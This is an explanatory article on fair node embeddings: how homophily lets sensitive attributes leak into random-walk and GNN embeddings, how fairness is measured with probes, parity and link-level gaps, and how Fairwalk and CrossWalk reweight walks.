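# Fair node embeddings: fairness terms in unsupervised graph embeddings and in models trained end to end for one task

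## How does a sensitive attribute get into a node embedding?

A graph is a set of nodes and a set of edges, each of which joins two nodes. In a social network, every member is a node and every friendship is an edge. Most prediction programs need each item as a row of numbers, so they cannot work on a graph directly. A node embedding provides this row as a short list of numbers, often about a hundred, that represents one node and reflects its links and sometimes its other data. Fair node embedding is the part of machine learning that tries to keep a sensitive attribute (a personal characteristic such as gender, race, age or region that should not drive the outcome) from shaping these lists or the decisions based on them. *A Survey on Fairness for Machine Learning on Graphs* (Laclau, Largeron and Choudhary, 2022) dates the field's first papers to 2019.

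The standard example is friend recommendation, where the system predicts which pairs of members who are not yet friends would become friends if it suggested them. This task is known as link prediction. The system scores each pair by multiplying the two members' embeddings entry by entry and adding up the results. Similar embeddings tend to give a high score, and the highest-scoring pairs become the suggestions. If women's embeddings resemble other women's, the suggestions will mostly pair members of the same gender.

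The pattern appears even without an embedding. In *FairSNA*, Saxena, Fletcher and Pechenizkiy (2024) took a Dutch school class of 17 girls and 9 boys with 63 friendships, removed about a tenth of the friendships, and scored the missing pairs with two classic formulas that count shared friends. Missing friendships between a girl and a boy scored lower than those within a gender, although neither formula uses gender. One class of 26 is weak evidence, but they report the same gap between pairs within a community and pairs across communities for nine such formulas on many real networks. They also point out that friendships on a large platform partly reflect its earlier recommendations, so a graph collected today may already contain the bias of an older system.

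### Random walks and message passing

Engineers usually make embeddings in one of two ways. One borrows from language modelling. Perozzi, Al-Rfou and Skiena (2014), in *DeepWalk*, had a program start at a node, move to a random neighbour, then to a random neighbour of that node, and so on for a fixed number of steps. They treated the resulting string of nodes as a sentence and applied skip-gram, a method that learns a vector for each word by using it to predict the words nearby. For each node v in a walk, training changes v's embedding so as to reduce

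−log Pr(nodes within w steps of v in the walk | embedding of v).

After many walks from every node, two nodes that keep turning up in the same company have similar embeddings.

Grover and Leskovec (2016), in *node2vec*, kept this objective and wrote the probability of meeting node n near node u as exp(f(n)·f(u)) divided by the sum of exp(f(v)·f(u)) over all nodes v, where f(u) is the embedding of u. The sum takes too long to compute on a large graph, so they approximate it from a sample of nodes. They also added two parameters, p and q, to the walk. Suppose the walk has just gone from t to v. Returning to t gets weight 1/p, moving to a node that is also a neighbour of t gets weight 1, and moving to any other neighbour of v gets weight 1/q. Setting p = q = 1 gives DeepWalk's uniform walk.

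The q setting in node2vec's random walks changes what the embedding captures. On a network of 77 characters from *Les Misérables*, a low q (0.5) produced clusters that followed the novel's subplots, while a high q (2) grouped characters with similar roles, such as those who connect one subplot to another. An attribute that follows communities should therefore be easier to infer from the embedding when q is low, though attributes can follow roles too.

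The other way is message passing, the mechanism of graph neural networks. Each node starts with a list of features, such as a member's age and interests. One layer of the network replaces each node's list with a weighted average of its own list and its neighbours' lists, then multiplies the result by a matrix of trained weights and applies a simple nonlinear function. For the graph convolutional network (GCN), a common design, Lin, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *BeMap*, write the averaging step as

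ĥᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ hⱼ,

where j runs over node i and its neighbours. In the plainest version every αᵢⱼ equals 1/(dᵢ + 1), with dᵢ the number of neighbours. After two layers a member's embedding also contains information from friends of friends.

Either method tends to give similar embeddings to nodes that share a neighbourhood. This is by design. Perozzi and colleagues wanted the distance between embeddings to measure social similarity, because this helps a model generalise in networks with homophily.

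### Homophily and how to measure it

Homophily is the tendency of nodes in the same group to link to each other more often than to others. The simplest measure is the share of edges that stay within a group, but that share is misleading when one group is much larger, since most edges would then fall inside it by chance. The assortativity coefficient corrects for this. Let eᵢⱼ be the fraction of edges that run from group i to group j, let aᵢ be the fraction that start in group i and let bᵢ be the fraction that end there. Then

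r = (Σᵢ eᵢᵢ − Σᵢ aᵢbᵢ) / (1 − Σᵢ aᵢbᵢ).

The sum of eᵢᵢ is the observed share of same-group edges, and the sum of aᵢbᵢ is the share expected if people linked without regard to group. An r of 1 means that nobody links outside their group, 0 means that links ignore the groups, and −1 means that every link is between groups. *Fairness-Aware Graph Neural Networks* (Chen, Rossi and colleagues, 2023) gives the same formula but mistakenly describes 0 as the case where all edges cross between groups. With two equal groups and 90% of edges inside them, r = (0.9 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.8.

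Laclau and colleagues list the coefficient for the graphs on which researchers usually test fair methods. Three of them show the range.

| Graph | Sensitive attribute | Same-group edges | Cross-group edges | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolBlogs (US political blogs) | Party | 15,203 | 1,575 | 0.81 |
| Pokec-z (part of a Slovak social network) | Region | 587,439 | 30,519 | 0.87 |
| Facebook friend lists | Gender | 46,359 | 41,875 | 0.09 |

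About 91% of the links between political blogs connect blogs aligned with the same party. On Facebook, only 53% of friendships are between people of the same gender. Laclau and colleagues recommend that Facebook graph as a sanity check, since a fairness method should change little there. A single homophily coefficient can hide differences between groups. For example, Saxena and colleagues cite Instagram data in which men showed much stronger homophily than women.

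### Why deleting the column fails

In a graph with homophily, deleting the gender or region column before training does not keep that attribute out of the node embeddings, and a small calculation shows why.

Suppose groups A and B are the same size, and a harmless-looking feature equals 1 for 70% of A and 30% of B. Guessing a person's group from their own feature is right 70% of the time. Now suppose each person has ten friends, nine of them from their own group, which makes r equal to 0.8, almost the figure for PolBlogs. The expected share of friends with a 1 is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66 for someone in A and 0.34 for someone in B. Someone who sees only the friends' features can therefore guess A if more than five friends have a 1, guess B if fewer than five do, and toss a coin at exactly five. For a person in A, the chance of six or more is 78.1% and the chance of exactly five is 14.2%,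 so the guess is right 78.1 + 7.1 = 85.2% of the time. By symmetry, the same holds for B. A GCN also averages in the person's own value, which raises the figure to 88%.

Averaging brings the two group means slightly closer together, from 0.70 and 0.30 to 0.66 and 0.34. But it cuts the standard deviation around each mean far more, from 0.46 to about 0.14, so the groups overlap much less. This depends on homophily. If five of the ten friends came from each group, the friends' average would have the same distribution for A and B, and guessing the group from it would be no better than chance. The calculation assumes that friends' features are independent given their groups. Real friends resemble each other in other ways too, which would make the gain smaller.

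Embeddings can separate by group even when the features do not differ between the groups at the start. *Fairness in Graph Mining* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a toy example in which the separation appears after information spreads over a graph with mostly same-group edges. This probably happens because averaging pulls every node toward the mean of its own cluster, and two clusters rarely have exactly the same mean.

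Lin and colleagues tested the effect of message passing on Pokec-z. They trained two networks to predict a label from features that did not include the sensitive attribute. Both had two layers and the same dimensions, but only one, a GCN, used message passing. They then froze each network's first layer and trained a probe, a new classifier that tries to predict the sensitive attribute from the embeddings. On the plain network's embeddings, the probe put everybody in the larger group, even people whose neighbours all belonged to the smaller one. On the GCN's embeddings, it was much more accurate for people with mostly smaller-group neighbours. The comparison isolates message passing well, but it covers only one graph, and the plain network's embeddings may still have contained a signal too weak to change the probe's predictions.

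Deleting the sensitive attribute's column doesn't change random-walk embeddings, because DeepWalk and node2vec don't use node attributes. In the imaginary network above, a uniform walk stays inside the group with probability 0.9 at each step. After k steps it is in its starting group with probability (1 + 0.8ᵏ)/2, which is 90% after one step, 82% after two and 76% after three. The average over ten steps, the window Grover and Leskovec used, is 68%. Skip-gram therefore trains each person's embedding to predict nodes about two-thirds of which belong to that person's group. Laclau and colleagues illustrate the result by running node2vec on two small synthetic graphs, each with two communities. The embeddings reflected the division between the sensitive groups when the communities nearly coincided with those groups (r = 0.51), but not when the attribute was independent of the communities (r =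 0.04).

This account of the problem still stands. Kariotakis and Konar (2026) start from it in *FairProp*, and *Subgraph Filtering for Fair Graph Neural Networks* (2026) describes the correlation as building up from layer to layer even when the inputs leave out the sensitive attribute. However, the amount that message passing adds varies more than these summaries suggest. In the imaginary network, the correlation between the number and the group rises from 0.40 for a person's own feature to 0.74 for the friends' average. *Improving Fairness in Graph Neural Networks via Mitigating Sensitive Attribute Leakage* (2022) tracked the same quantity on two benchmark graphs, German and Credit. On German, some features quickly became highly correlated with the sensitive attribute while others became less so. On Credit, the correlations changed more slowly, even though Credit has more homophily (0.96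 against 0.80). The paper attributes this to neighbours already having nearly the same features, so that averaging changes little. High homophily is therefore a sign that the attribute is recoverable, but it does not predict how much worse message passing will make the problem.

The network's design also matters. *On Graph Neural Network Fairness in the Presence of Heterophilous Neighborhoods* (2022) compared networks that assume linked nodes are alike with networks built for graphs where linked nodes often differ. The first kind amplified the bias in the features faster, and the second kind was fairer on average without performing worse.

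### Where a correction can go

Researchers group the remedies by when they act. Pre-processing changes the data before training, for instance by adding or removing edges. In-processing changes the training, through the loss, the walks or the layers. Post-processing corrects the trained model's embeddings or predictions without changing the model. Any embedding method can use a repaired graph, but Laclau and colleagues warn that a later model could still recover the attribute from what remains. Saxena and colleagues add that repair needs the whole network in advance, which is impractical for a large platform that changes constantly.

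Laclau and colleagues divide in-processing methods into two families. Unsupervised embeddings are learned from the graph's structure, without labels from any later task. DeepWalk, the standard example, was meant to produce one set of embeddings for many tasks. End-to-end models train the embeddings and the predictor for one task together, on that task's loss. The distinction predates the fairness literature. Grover and Leskovec contrasted features tuned to a single task, which are accurate but slow to train, with features learned without regard to the task, which can come close in accuracy. The difference is larger for fairness, because the designer of an end-to-end model knows what it will be used to decide and can penalise unequal decisions directly. The designer of an unsupervised embedding does not know how others will use it, and so can only try to remove the attribute from the embedding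 itself.

Unsupervised embeddings are easy to distinguish from end-to-end models in node classification, because someone has to supply labels, such as which borrowers repaid their loans, and training either used them or did not. The distinction is less clear in link prediction, where the graph's edges are both the training signal and the thing to predict. One approach is to take node2vec embeddings, combine the vectors of two people into one for the pair, and train a small classifier to tell real edges from absent ones. Another is to train a graph neural network to score edges from the start. By convention, the node2vec embeddings are unsupervised and the graph neural network is end-to-end, although both learned from the same edges.

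The surveys accordingly disagree about where some methods belong.

| Method | Laclau and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Kariotakis and Konar |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBayes: puts the attribute into the prior of a Bayesian embedding | In-processing, unsupervised | In-processing | In-processing, aimed at the embeddings |
| FIPR: adds a fairness penalty to a model of link probabilities | In-processing, end-to-end | In-processing | Not classified |
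| UGE: learns embeddings as if from a graph without the bias | In-processing, end-to-end | Pre-processing | Not classified |
| FairGNN: trains a classifier against an adversary that guesses the attribute | In-processing, end-to-end | Post-processing | In-processing, through an added training term |
| CFC: filters the attribute out of embeddings, also with adversaries | Post-processing | Post-processing | In-processing, aimed at the embeddings |

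The split between DeBayes and FIPR is the oddest, since Laclau and colleagues describe FIPR as a generalisation of the idea behind DeBayes. They seem to separate the two because FIPR's penalty acts on predicted links. CFC is classified in different ways because its filters sit after the part of the model that produces the embeddings, which looks like post-processing, but the filters need training of their own.

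For anyone choosing a method, whether its fairness term acts on the embeddings or on the predictions matters more than the stage. Kariotakis and Konar object that CFC, DeBayes and a third method, NIFTY, aim at fair embeddings without specifying how that fairness carries over to a later task.

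## What counts as a fair embedding, and how is it measured?

Researchers call an embedding fair in two senses. In one, the embedding contains no information about the sensitive attribute. In the other, a model that uses the embedding makes decisions that treat the sensitive groups alike. Checking the first requires only the embeddings and each person's group, while checking the second also requires a task, a trained predictor and, for some measures, the true answers.

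A system can be fair in one sense and unfair in the other. *DeBayes* (Buyl and De Bie, 2020) uses a model that predicts a link from two people's embeddings and a prior, which is an estimate of how likely the link is before the embeddings are considered. If the prior favours pairs of the same gender, the predictions will too, even when the embeddings contain no information about gender. *FairPGT* (Ghodsi, Seyedi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar mismatch in a network trained to sort nodes into clusters. The training could penalise unfair clusters or unbalanced attention (the weights with which the network mixes other nodes' information into a node's embedding). On synthetic graphs whose communities closely matched the sensitive groups, penalising only the clusters left attention tilted toward the opposite group, while balancing only the attention left the clusters unfair.

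### Invariance

The strictest standard for an embedding's contents is invariance. Bose and Hamilton (2019), in *Compositional Fairness Constraints for Graph Embeddings*, motivate it with an imaginary button on a film site: "Please ignore my gender when recommending movies". A user who presses it expects the same recommendations whatever their gender, so the score of every film should be statistically independent of gender. Enforcing this film by film would mean millions of constraints. But if the score depends on the user only through the user's embedding z, one constraint covers them all: z must be independent of the attribute a. Bose and Hamilton write this as I(z; a) = 0, where I is the mutual information,

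I(z; a) = Σₐ ∫ p(z, a) log [ p(z, a) / (p(z) p(a)) ] dz.

The fraction compares how often an embedding and a group occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated. The result is never negative, and it is zero only when knowing the embedding does not change the probability of any group. In theory, a value of zero also gives demographic parity for any prediction that uses only the embedding.

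Giving everyone the same embedding achieves invariance but is useless, so a fairness score needs a utility score beside it. Bose and Hamilton acknowledge that invariance to several attributes separately does not protect their combinations. Suppose young women, old women, young men and old men are equally common, and one entry of the embedding is 1 for young women and old men and 0 for everyone else. This entry by itself reveals neither gender nor age, but anyone who also knows a person's age can work out their gender.

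One way to check invariance is to compare the groups' embeddings as clouds of points. Dong and colleagues give the Wasserstein distance as the usual choice. It is the smallest average distance that the points of one cloud must move to match the other, and it is zero exactly when the distributions are the same. A nonzero value is harder to interpret, because halving every entry of every embedding halves the distance without removing any information.

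### The probe and the representation bias score

Mutual information depends on the true distribution of the embeddings, which nobody knows. Researchers therefore usually test for leaks by training a probe on the frozen embeddings and scoring it on held-out nodes, because a flexible classifier can memorise its training nodes. Buyl and De Bie, for example, trained on 80% of the nodes and tested on the rest.

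Plain accuracy is a poor score when the groups differ in size. If 90% of people belong to one group, a probe that always names that group is right 90% of the time and has learned nothing. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies within each group, gives such a probe 50%. AUC solves the problem differently. For a group s, let AUCₛ be the chance that the probe gives a random member of s a higher score for "belongs to s" than it gives a random non-member. Buyl and De Bie average these values, weighted by group size, and name the result representation bias (RB):

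RB = Σₛ (|Vₛ| / |V|) · AUCₛ,

where Vₛ is the set of nodes in group s and V is the set of all nodes. With groups of 60, 30 and 10 people and AUCs of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, RB is 0.48 + 0.18 + 0.05 = 0.71. A value of 0.5 means that the probe does no better than guessing, and 1 means that it separates the groups perfectly.

The formula printed in *DeBayes* has the weight 1/|Vₛ| instead, which contradicts the paper's description. With two groups of 1,000 people, the printed formula could never give more than 0.002. The mistake seems to be only in the printed formula, since the reported scores lie in the normal range, but Laclau and colleagues repeat it in their survey.

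*Graph Learning with Localized Neighborhood Fairness* (Chen, Rossi and colleagues, 2022) also marks lower AUC scores as better, even below 0.5. On WebKB, a graph of 265 nodes in five groups, it reports scores from 0.20 to 0.26. An AUC of 0.2 is no fairer than one of 0.8, because reversing the probe's ranking turns one into the other. The reported scores may instead be accuracies, since random guessing among five equal groups has an accuracy of 0.2.

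### Why the probe must be new, and strong

Many methods remove an attribute with an adversary, a second model trained to predict the attribute while the main model is trained to make those predictions fail. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) shows why the adversary's final accuracy is a poor measure of fairness. Elazar and Goldberg trained a model to classify the sentiment of tweets, with an adversary that predicted the author's race from the model's internal representation. Half the tweets came from each of two racial groups, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

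After 50 passes through the data, Elazar and Goldberg's adversary was right 49.0% of the time, about chance, which looked like complete removal. They then froze the representations and trained a new classifier with the same design on the same data. It reached 56.0%, compared with 64.5% without any adversary, so the training had removed a little over half of the signal above chance. On tweets that had played no part in the adversarial training, the new classifier reached 59.7%. The adversary missed the remaining signal because the main model keeps adjusting to whatever the adversary has just learned. A low adversary score therefore shows only that the main model can defeat that one adversary. Bose and Hamilton accordingly test with a new classifier of the same capacity as their adversary.

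A probe's capacity matters as much as its novelty. Suppose each embedding has two entries. Half of group A has the embedding (1, 1) and half has (−1, −1), while half of group B has (1, −1) and half has (−1, 1). A linear probe scores each person with a weighted sum of the two entries. Whatever the weights, both groups' scores are symmetric around zero, so the AUC is 0.5. But the product of the two entries is 1 for everyone in group A and −1 for everyone in group B, so a probe that can multiply them can identify every person's group.

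Real embeddings behave similarly. The next table compares a linear probe with a small neural network on the same embeddings. Two rows come from *FairSplit* (Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues, 2026), which covers images and tabular data rather than graphs. The other, from Chen and colleagues (2022), is for FairAdj, a method that adjusts a graph's connections to make link prediction fairer.

| Embeddings | Score | Linear probe | Neural network probe | Chance |
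|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of faces, gender removed by FairSplit | Balanced accuracy | 50–64% | 89–97% | 50% |
| COMPAS criminal-justice records, four groups, FairSplit | Balanced accuracy | 25.3% | 35.2% | 25% |
| Gene network of 1,103 nodes, FairAdj | AUC | 0.537 | 0.622 | 0.5 |

On the face photographs, a small neural network could still recover gender almost every time, even though gender seemed nearly gone when measured with the linear probe alone. Changing the probe can also erase a method's lead. Shkabrii and colleagues compared nine models on Adult, a table of census records. With the linear probe, FairSplit scored 60.5% and the others scored between 68.9% and 80.0%. With the neural network, all nine scored between 78.5% and 80.6%, including the one that had no fairness term.

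Buyl and De Bie saw the same thing in graphs when they tried to hide the continent of computer scientists in a co-authorship network. Logistic regression, a linear probe, became worse at guessing the continent, but a non-linear classifier still separated the groups well. On film ratings, both probes fell to chance for gender, age and occupation, which is much better evidence that the information was removed.

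If a probe can predict the sensitive attribute from an embedding, the embedding contains information about that attribute, but a failed probe shows only that one kind of classifier, trained on a certain number of nodes, did not find it. A linear probe is still useful when every later model will also be linear, since those models cannot use information that a linear probe cannot detect.

### Measuring decisions about nodes

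Let y be a node's true label, ŷ the model's prediction and s its group, with each taking the value 0 or 1. The demographic parity gap compares how often the groups receive the positive prediction:

ΔDP = | P(ŷ = 1 | s = 0) − P(ŷ = 1 | s = 1) |.

The equal opportunity gap makes the same comparison only among nodes whose true label is positive:

ΔEO = | P(ŷ = 1 | y = 1, s = 0) − P(ŷ = 1 | y = 1, s = 1) |.

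Suppose a bank's model decides on ten loan applications. The last column shows what the model would decide on the same application with the group switched.

| Person | Group | Would repay (y) | Approved (ŷ) | Approved if group switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | A | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 | A | yes | no | yes |
| 4 | A | yes | no | yes |
| 5 | A | no | no | no |
| 6 | B | yes | yes | yes |
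| 7 | B | yes | yes | yes |
| 8 | B | no | no | no |
| 9 | B | no | no | no |
| 10 | B | no | no | no |

The model approves two of five people in each group, so the demographic parity gap is |0.4 − 0.4| = 0. Among those who would repay, it approves two of four in group A and two of two in group B, so the equal opportunity gap is |0.5 − 1| = 0.5. A model that predicted every repayment correctly would instead approve four people in A and two in B, for a demographic parity gap of 0.4 and an equal opportunity gap of 0.

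The choice between demographic parity and equal opportunity depends on how far one trusts the labels. Buyl and De Bie note that demographic parity can penalise a perfect predictor for reflecting a real difference between groups. Equal opportunity avoids this, but it takes the labels as given. If the labels record past discrimination, such as hiring decisions by biased managers, a model can reproduce that discrimination and still have no equal opportunity gap.

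Two models can have very different parity gaps but similar equal opportunity gaps. *Addressing Shortcomings in Fair Graph Learning Datasets* (Qian, Mao and colleagues, 2024) reports an example on Bail, a graph of 18,876 defendants with race as the sensitive attribute. A plain neural network that ignored the graph had a parity gap of 0.76 percentage points, and a GCN had a gap of 7.43. Their equal opportunity gaps were 4.42 and 4.31.

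The variance of accuracy across groups asks whether the model works equally well for everyone. With G groups, accuracy A_g in group g and average Ā over the groups, it is

Var = (1/G) Σ_g (A_g − Ā)².

In the loan example the accuracies are 0.6 and 1.0, so the variance is (0.2² + 0.2²)/2 = 0.04. For two groups, the variance is the square of half the accuracy gap, so a large gap can give a small variance. The variance is also zero for a model that is equally inaccurate for every group.

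The counterfactual unfairness score is the share of nodes whose predicted label changes when their sensitive attribute changes and the other features stay as they are:

U = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[ ŷᵢ(sᵢ) ≠ ŷᵢ(1 − sᵢ) ],

where n is the number of nodes and 1[·] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Persons 3 and 4 would get their loans if they belonged to group B, so U is 2/10, or 20%, although the parity gap is zero. This score has a large blind spot. A model that never receives the attribute as an input scores a perfect 0, even if it infers the attribute from a person's friends.

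Dong and colleagues describe a broader version that also lets the neighbours' attributes change, along with any features and links the attribute would have influenced. Researchers approximate it because an exact computation would need a causal model of how gender or race shapes a social network, and because n nodes with a binary attribute have 2ⁿ possible assignments.

### Measuring decisions about links

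A predicted link has two ends, so the measures compare kinds of pairs. Write P(u, v) for the predicted score of a link between u and v. The dyadic parity gap is

Δdyadic = | average of P(u, v) over pairs with sᵤ = sᵥ − average of P(u, v) over pairs with sᵤ ≠ sᵥ |.

Buyl and De Bie use a stricter version. They average the scores separately for each combination of groups and report the largest difference between any two averages. Suppose pairs of men average 0.6, pairs of women 0.2, and mixed pairs 0.4. With as many men as women, the dyadic gap is zero because it averages the men's and women's pairs together, while the stricter gap is 0.4. Equal opportunity for links is measured the same way, but only over pairs that actually have a link.

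A gap between link scores can also understate the problem when the scores are very small. The co-authorship network in *DeBayes* has 3,980 people and 6,965 links, or about one link for every 1,100 possible pairs, so realistic link probabilities are tiny. A gap of 0.001 could mean that one kind of pair is twice as likely to get a link as another. One of the measures Laclau and colleagues use, disparate impact, would make such a difference clear because it divides the rate for cross-group pairs by the rate for same-group pairs. Its ideal value is 1, whereas the ideal gap is 0.

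### Why published numbers are hard to compare

The two families tend to report different measures. Papers on unsupervised embeddings report probe scores and usually test link prediction as well. Papers on end-to-end node classification report the demographic parity and equal opportunity gaps alongside accuracy, and those on counterfactual fairness add the unfairness score. Papers on end-to-end link prediction report a dyadic gap. *A Benchmark for Fairness-Aware Graph Learning* (2024) evaluated ten methods under one protocol on seven graphs, but only for node classification.

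The same label can refer to different measures. "EO" means equal opportunity in Qian and colleagues' tables but equalised odds in Chen and colleagues' 2022 paper. Equalised odds also compares the groups' false positive rates and is usually the larger of the two gaps. Some researchers compute parity from final decisions and others from probabilities. If a model gives everyone in one group a probability of 0.51 and everyone in the other 0.49, the gap is 2 percentage points by probability and 100 by decision. With more than two groups, some researchers report the largest difference in approval rates and others the variance. For rates of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, the largest difference is 0.2 and the variance is about 0.007.

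The rule for choosing which version of a model to keep also matters, because training produces a slightly different model after each pass through the data. Qian and colleagues trained NIFTY, a fairness method for graph neural networks, on a graph of 1,000 German credit customers and applied three selection rules from the literature.

| Rule for picking the model | Accuracy | Parity gap | Equal opportunity gap |
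|---|---|---|---|
| Fairest among those above a set accuracy and AUC | 69.20% | 2.58 | 0.63 |
| Lowest validation loss | 69.20% | 8.16 | 4.62 |
| Highest validation AUC | 61.60% | 5.55 | 1.02 |

The parity gap varies threefold with no change to the method. Qian and colleagues point out that the original NIFTY experiments selected the model with the lowest loss for NIFTY but the one with the highest AUC for FairGNN. They propose keeping only models that reach at least 90% of the best validation accuracy, AUC and F1 (a score that balances missed positives against false ones), then choosing the fairest.

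Results still vary between training runs under a common rule. When Qian and colleagues applied their rule to Pokec-z, FairGNN had a parity gap of 2.41 points with a standard deviation of 1.50, and the plain neural network that ignored the graph had a gap of 2.76 with a standard deviation of 0.72.

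## How can random walks be changed to make embeddings fairer?

Skip-gram learns only from the lists of nodes that the random walks produce. An engineer can therefore make DeepWalk or node2vec embeddings fairer by keeping the training procedure and changing how the walk picks its next node, so that nodes from other groups appear more often in each node's lists. Fairwalk and CrossWalk are the best-known methods of this kind. Both require the sensitive group of every node.

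### Fairwalk: choose the group first

Rahman, Surma and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwalk*, replaced the uniform choice among neighbours with a choice in two stages. At each node, the program

1. lists the sensitive groups that occur among the node's neighbours,
2. picks one of those groups, each with the same probability whatever its size,
3. picks a neighbour at random within that group and moves there.

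If a node has neighbours from k groups, and n of them belong to a particular group, the random walk moves to each of those n with probability 1/(k·n). Skip-gram then trains on the walks as usual.

If a user has eight friends in group A and two in group B, a uniform walk moves to each friend with probability 0.1, so it enters group B with probability 0.2. Fairwalk raises the probability of entering group B to 0.5. The walk is then four times as likely to move to a given friend in B (0.25) as to a given friend in A (0.0625).

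Fairwalk's rule does not depend on the user's own group. If the user belongs to A, the rule makes the walk leave the group more often. If the user belongs to B, most of their friends are in the other group, so the rule lowers the chance of leaving from 0.8 to 0.5.

The effect on training can be large. In the earlier imaginary network, where everyone has nine friends in their own group and one in the other, about 68% of the nodes a random walk visits within ten steps of a person belong to that person's group. Under Fairwalk, each step is equally likely to land in either group, so the figure falls to 50%. This is a best case because everyone in this network has a friend in the other group.

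### The Instagram experiment

Rahman and colleagues tested Fairwalk on friend recommendation with data they collected from Instagram in 2016, counting two users as friends if they followed each other. The Los Angeles graph had 82,607 users and 482,305 friendships, and the London graph had 53,902 users and 165,184 friendships. They used Face++, a face-analysis service, to infer gender and race from profile photos. They kept only users for whom confidence in the most likely label was at least 20 percentage points higher than in the next, which reduces labeling errors but does not remove them.

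They hid a fifth of the friendships and trained embeddings on the rest, using 20 walks of 80 steps from each user. They then trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to tell friends from non-friends. The candidates for each user were the 100 non-friends with the most similar embeddings, and the system recommended the top-scoring fifth of all candidate pairs.

Rahman and colleagues sorted pairs by the groups of both people, which gives four kinds of pair for gender and nine for race. For each kind, they divided the number of recommended pairs by the number of possible pairs, and they defined bias as the variance of these rates. Keeping the kinds separate reveals differences that the dyadic parity gap can miss because it combines them. Oldenburg, de Kam and colleagues (2026) confirmed this problem for ranked link predictions in *Fairness in Link Prediction Beyond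 Demographic Parity*. Rahman and colleagues also computed the variance of the raw counts, which is lowest when a system recommends every kind of pair equally often.

| Reduction compared with node2vec | Los Angeles, gender | Los Angeles, race | London, gender | London, race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of recommendation rates | 61% | 68% | 91% | 61% |
| Variance of recommendation counts | 36% | 23% | 26% | 21% |

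The improvement looks bigger measured by variance than by standard deviation, which is on the same scale as the rates. A 61% cut in variance is a 38% cut in standard deviation, and a 91% cut in variance is a 70% cut. The 91% figure is also doubtful, since the variances printed in the paper (1.1 × 10⁻⁸ before and 0.2 × 10⁻⁸ after) imply about 82%. The direction of the improvement is still clear, because in both cities Fairwalk recommended fewer people of the same gender or race and more of a different gender or race.

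A third measure asked how far each group's share of the average user's recommendations was from an equal share, which for three races is one third. Converting the reported gaps for Los Angeles back into shares gives this:

| Los Angeles | African | Caucasian | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of users | 21.9% | 72.2% | 5.9% |
| Share of recommendations, node2vec | 21.8% | 72.0% | 6.1% |
| Share of recommendations, Fairwalk | 27.9% | 62.1% | 9.9% |

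On average, node2vec's recommendations already matched the make-up of the sample almost exactly. They count as biased here only because the measure defines fairness as equal thirds. If the target were recommendations in proportion to the population, Fairwalk would have moved the average shares away from it. Rahman and colleagues note that one could tune the method to preserve the real ratio between groups instead.

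Fairwalk's precision (the share of recommended pairs who were friends) and recall (the share of hidden friendships it recommended) were always lower than node2vec's, and lower for race than for gender. Rahman and colleagues explain that the hidden friendships come from a network that is already biased, so a system that departs from it will score worse. This is probably part of the reason, but nobody showed the recommendations to users, so the experiment cannot distinguish good suggestions that the old network lacked from bad ones.

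*Fairwalk* did not test whether a classifier could still predict gender or race from its embeddings. *FairDrop* (2021) ran this kind of test on friendship and co-authorship graphs. It compared Fairwalk with node2vec trained after randomly removing edges, mostly between nodes in the same group. Fairwalk hid the sensitive attribute less well than this version of node2vec but predicted links more accurately.

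### Nodes far from the other group

If all of a user's friends belong to one group, Fairwalk always picks that group and then a friend at random, so it chooses the next node as a uniform walk does. A graph with strong homophily may have many such users.

Their walks can still cross to the other group later. Suppose a user in group A has ten friends, all in A, and only one of them, the eight-and-two user from above, has friends in group B. A uniform walk reaches B in two steps with probability 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, and Fairwalk does so with probability 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. Even if every walk went from the eight-and-two user to B, the probability would be only 0.1, because Fairwalk doesn't make the walk more likely to reach that user.

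### CrossWalk: steer towards the border

*CrossWalk* (Khajehnejad et al., 2021) aims to make embeddings fairer by changing the weights of the graph's edges before any embedding algorithm runs, so it works with both DeepWalk and node2vec.

It starts by scoring how close each node v is to other groups. The program runs r short random walks of d nodes each from v and computes

m(v) = (visits to nodes outside v's group) / (r · d).

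For example, ten walks of six nodes each make 60 visits. If nine of those visits are to nodes in other groups, m(v) is 0.15.

The program then gives each edge from v a new weight. Let w(v, u) be the old weight, which is 1 everywhere in an unweighted graph. If the neighbour u belongs to v's own group, the new weight is

w′(v, u) = w(v, u) · (1 − α) · m(u)ᵖ / Σ_z w(v, z) m(z)ᵖ,

where z runs over v's neighbours in its own group. If u belongs to another group c, it is

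w′(v, u) = w(v, u) · α · m(u)ᵖ / ( |R_v| · Σ_z w(v, z) m(z)ᵖ ),

where z runs over v's neighbours in c, and |R_v| is the number of other groups among v's neighbours. The walk then chooses its next node in proportion to these weights.

The parameter α, between 0 and 1, sets the probability that the walk leaves its current group at any node with neighbours both inside and outside that group. The exponent p, which is unrelated to node2vec's p, sets how strongly the walk is biased towards neighbours near the border between groups. If the user with eight friends in one group and two in the other belongs to group A and α is 0.3, the walk moves to B with probability 0.3. The table applies when friends in the same group have the same closeness score.

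| Walk | Chance of moving to B | Chance for each friend in A | Chance for each friend in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Fairwalk | 0.5 | 0.0625 | 0.25 |
| CrossWalk, α = 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0875 | 0.15 |
| CrossWalk, α = 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1125 | 0.05 |

In the last row, CrossWalk crosses between groups less often than a uniform walk. Khajehnejad and colleagues point out that this happens whenever α is smaller than the share of a node's neighbours in other groups, and they recommend a larger α for graphs with more links between groups. However, a single α applies to every node. If the same user belonged to group B and had eight of ten friends outside it, α = 0.3 would cut the walk's chance of leaving the group from 0.8 to 0.3.

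Closeness matters most for the user whose ten friends are all in A. α has no effect on a step from this user, because none of the friends is in another group. Suppose the friend with links to B has a closeness score five times that of each of the other nine. The walk then moves to that friend with probability 5/14, or 0.36, if p = 1, and 25/34, or 0.74, if p = 2. With α = 0.3 at the next step, the chance of reaching B in two steps is 0.11 for p = 1 and 0.22 for p = 2, compared with 0.05 for Fairwalk.

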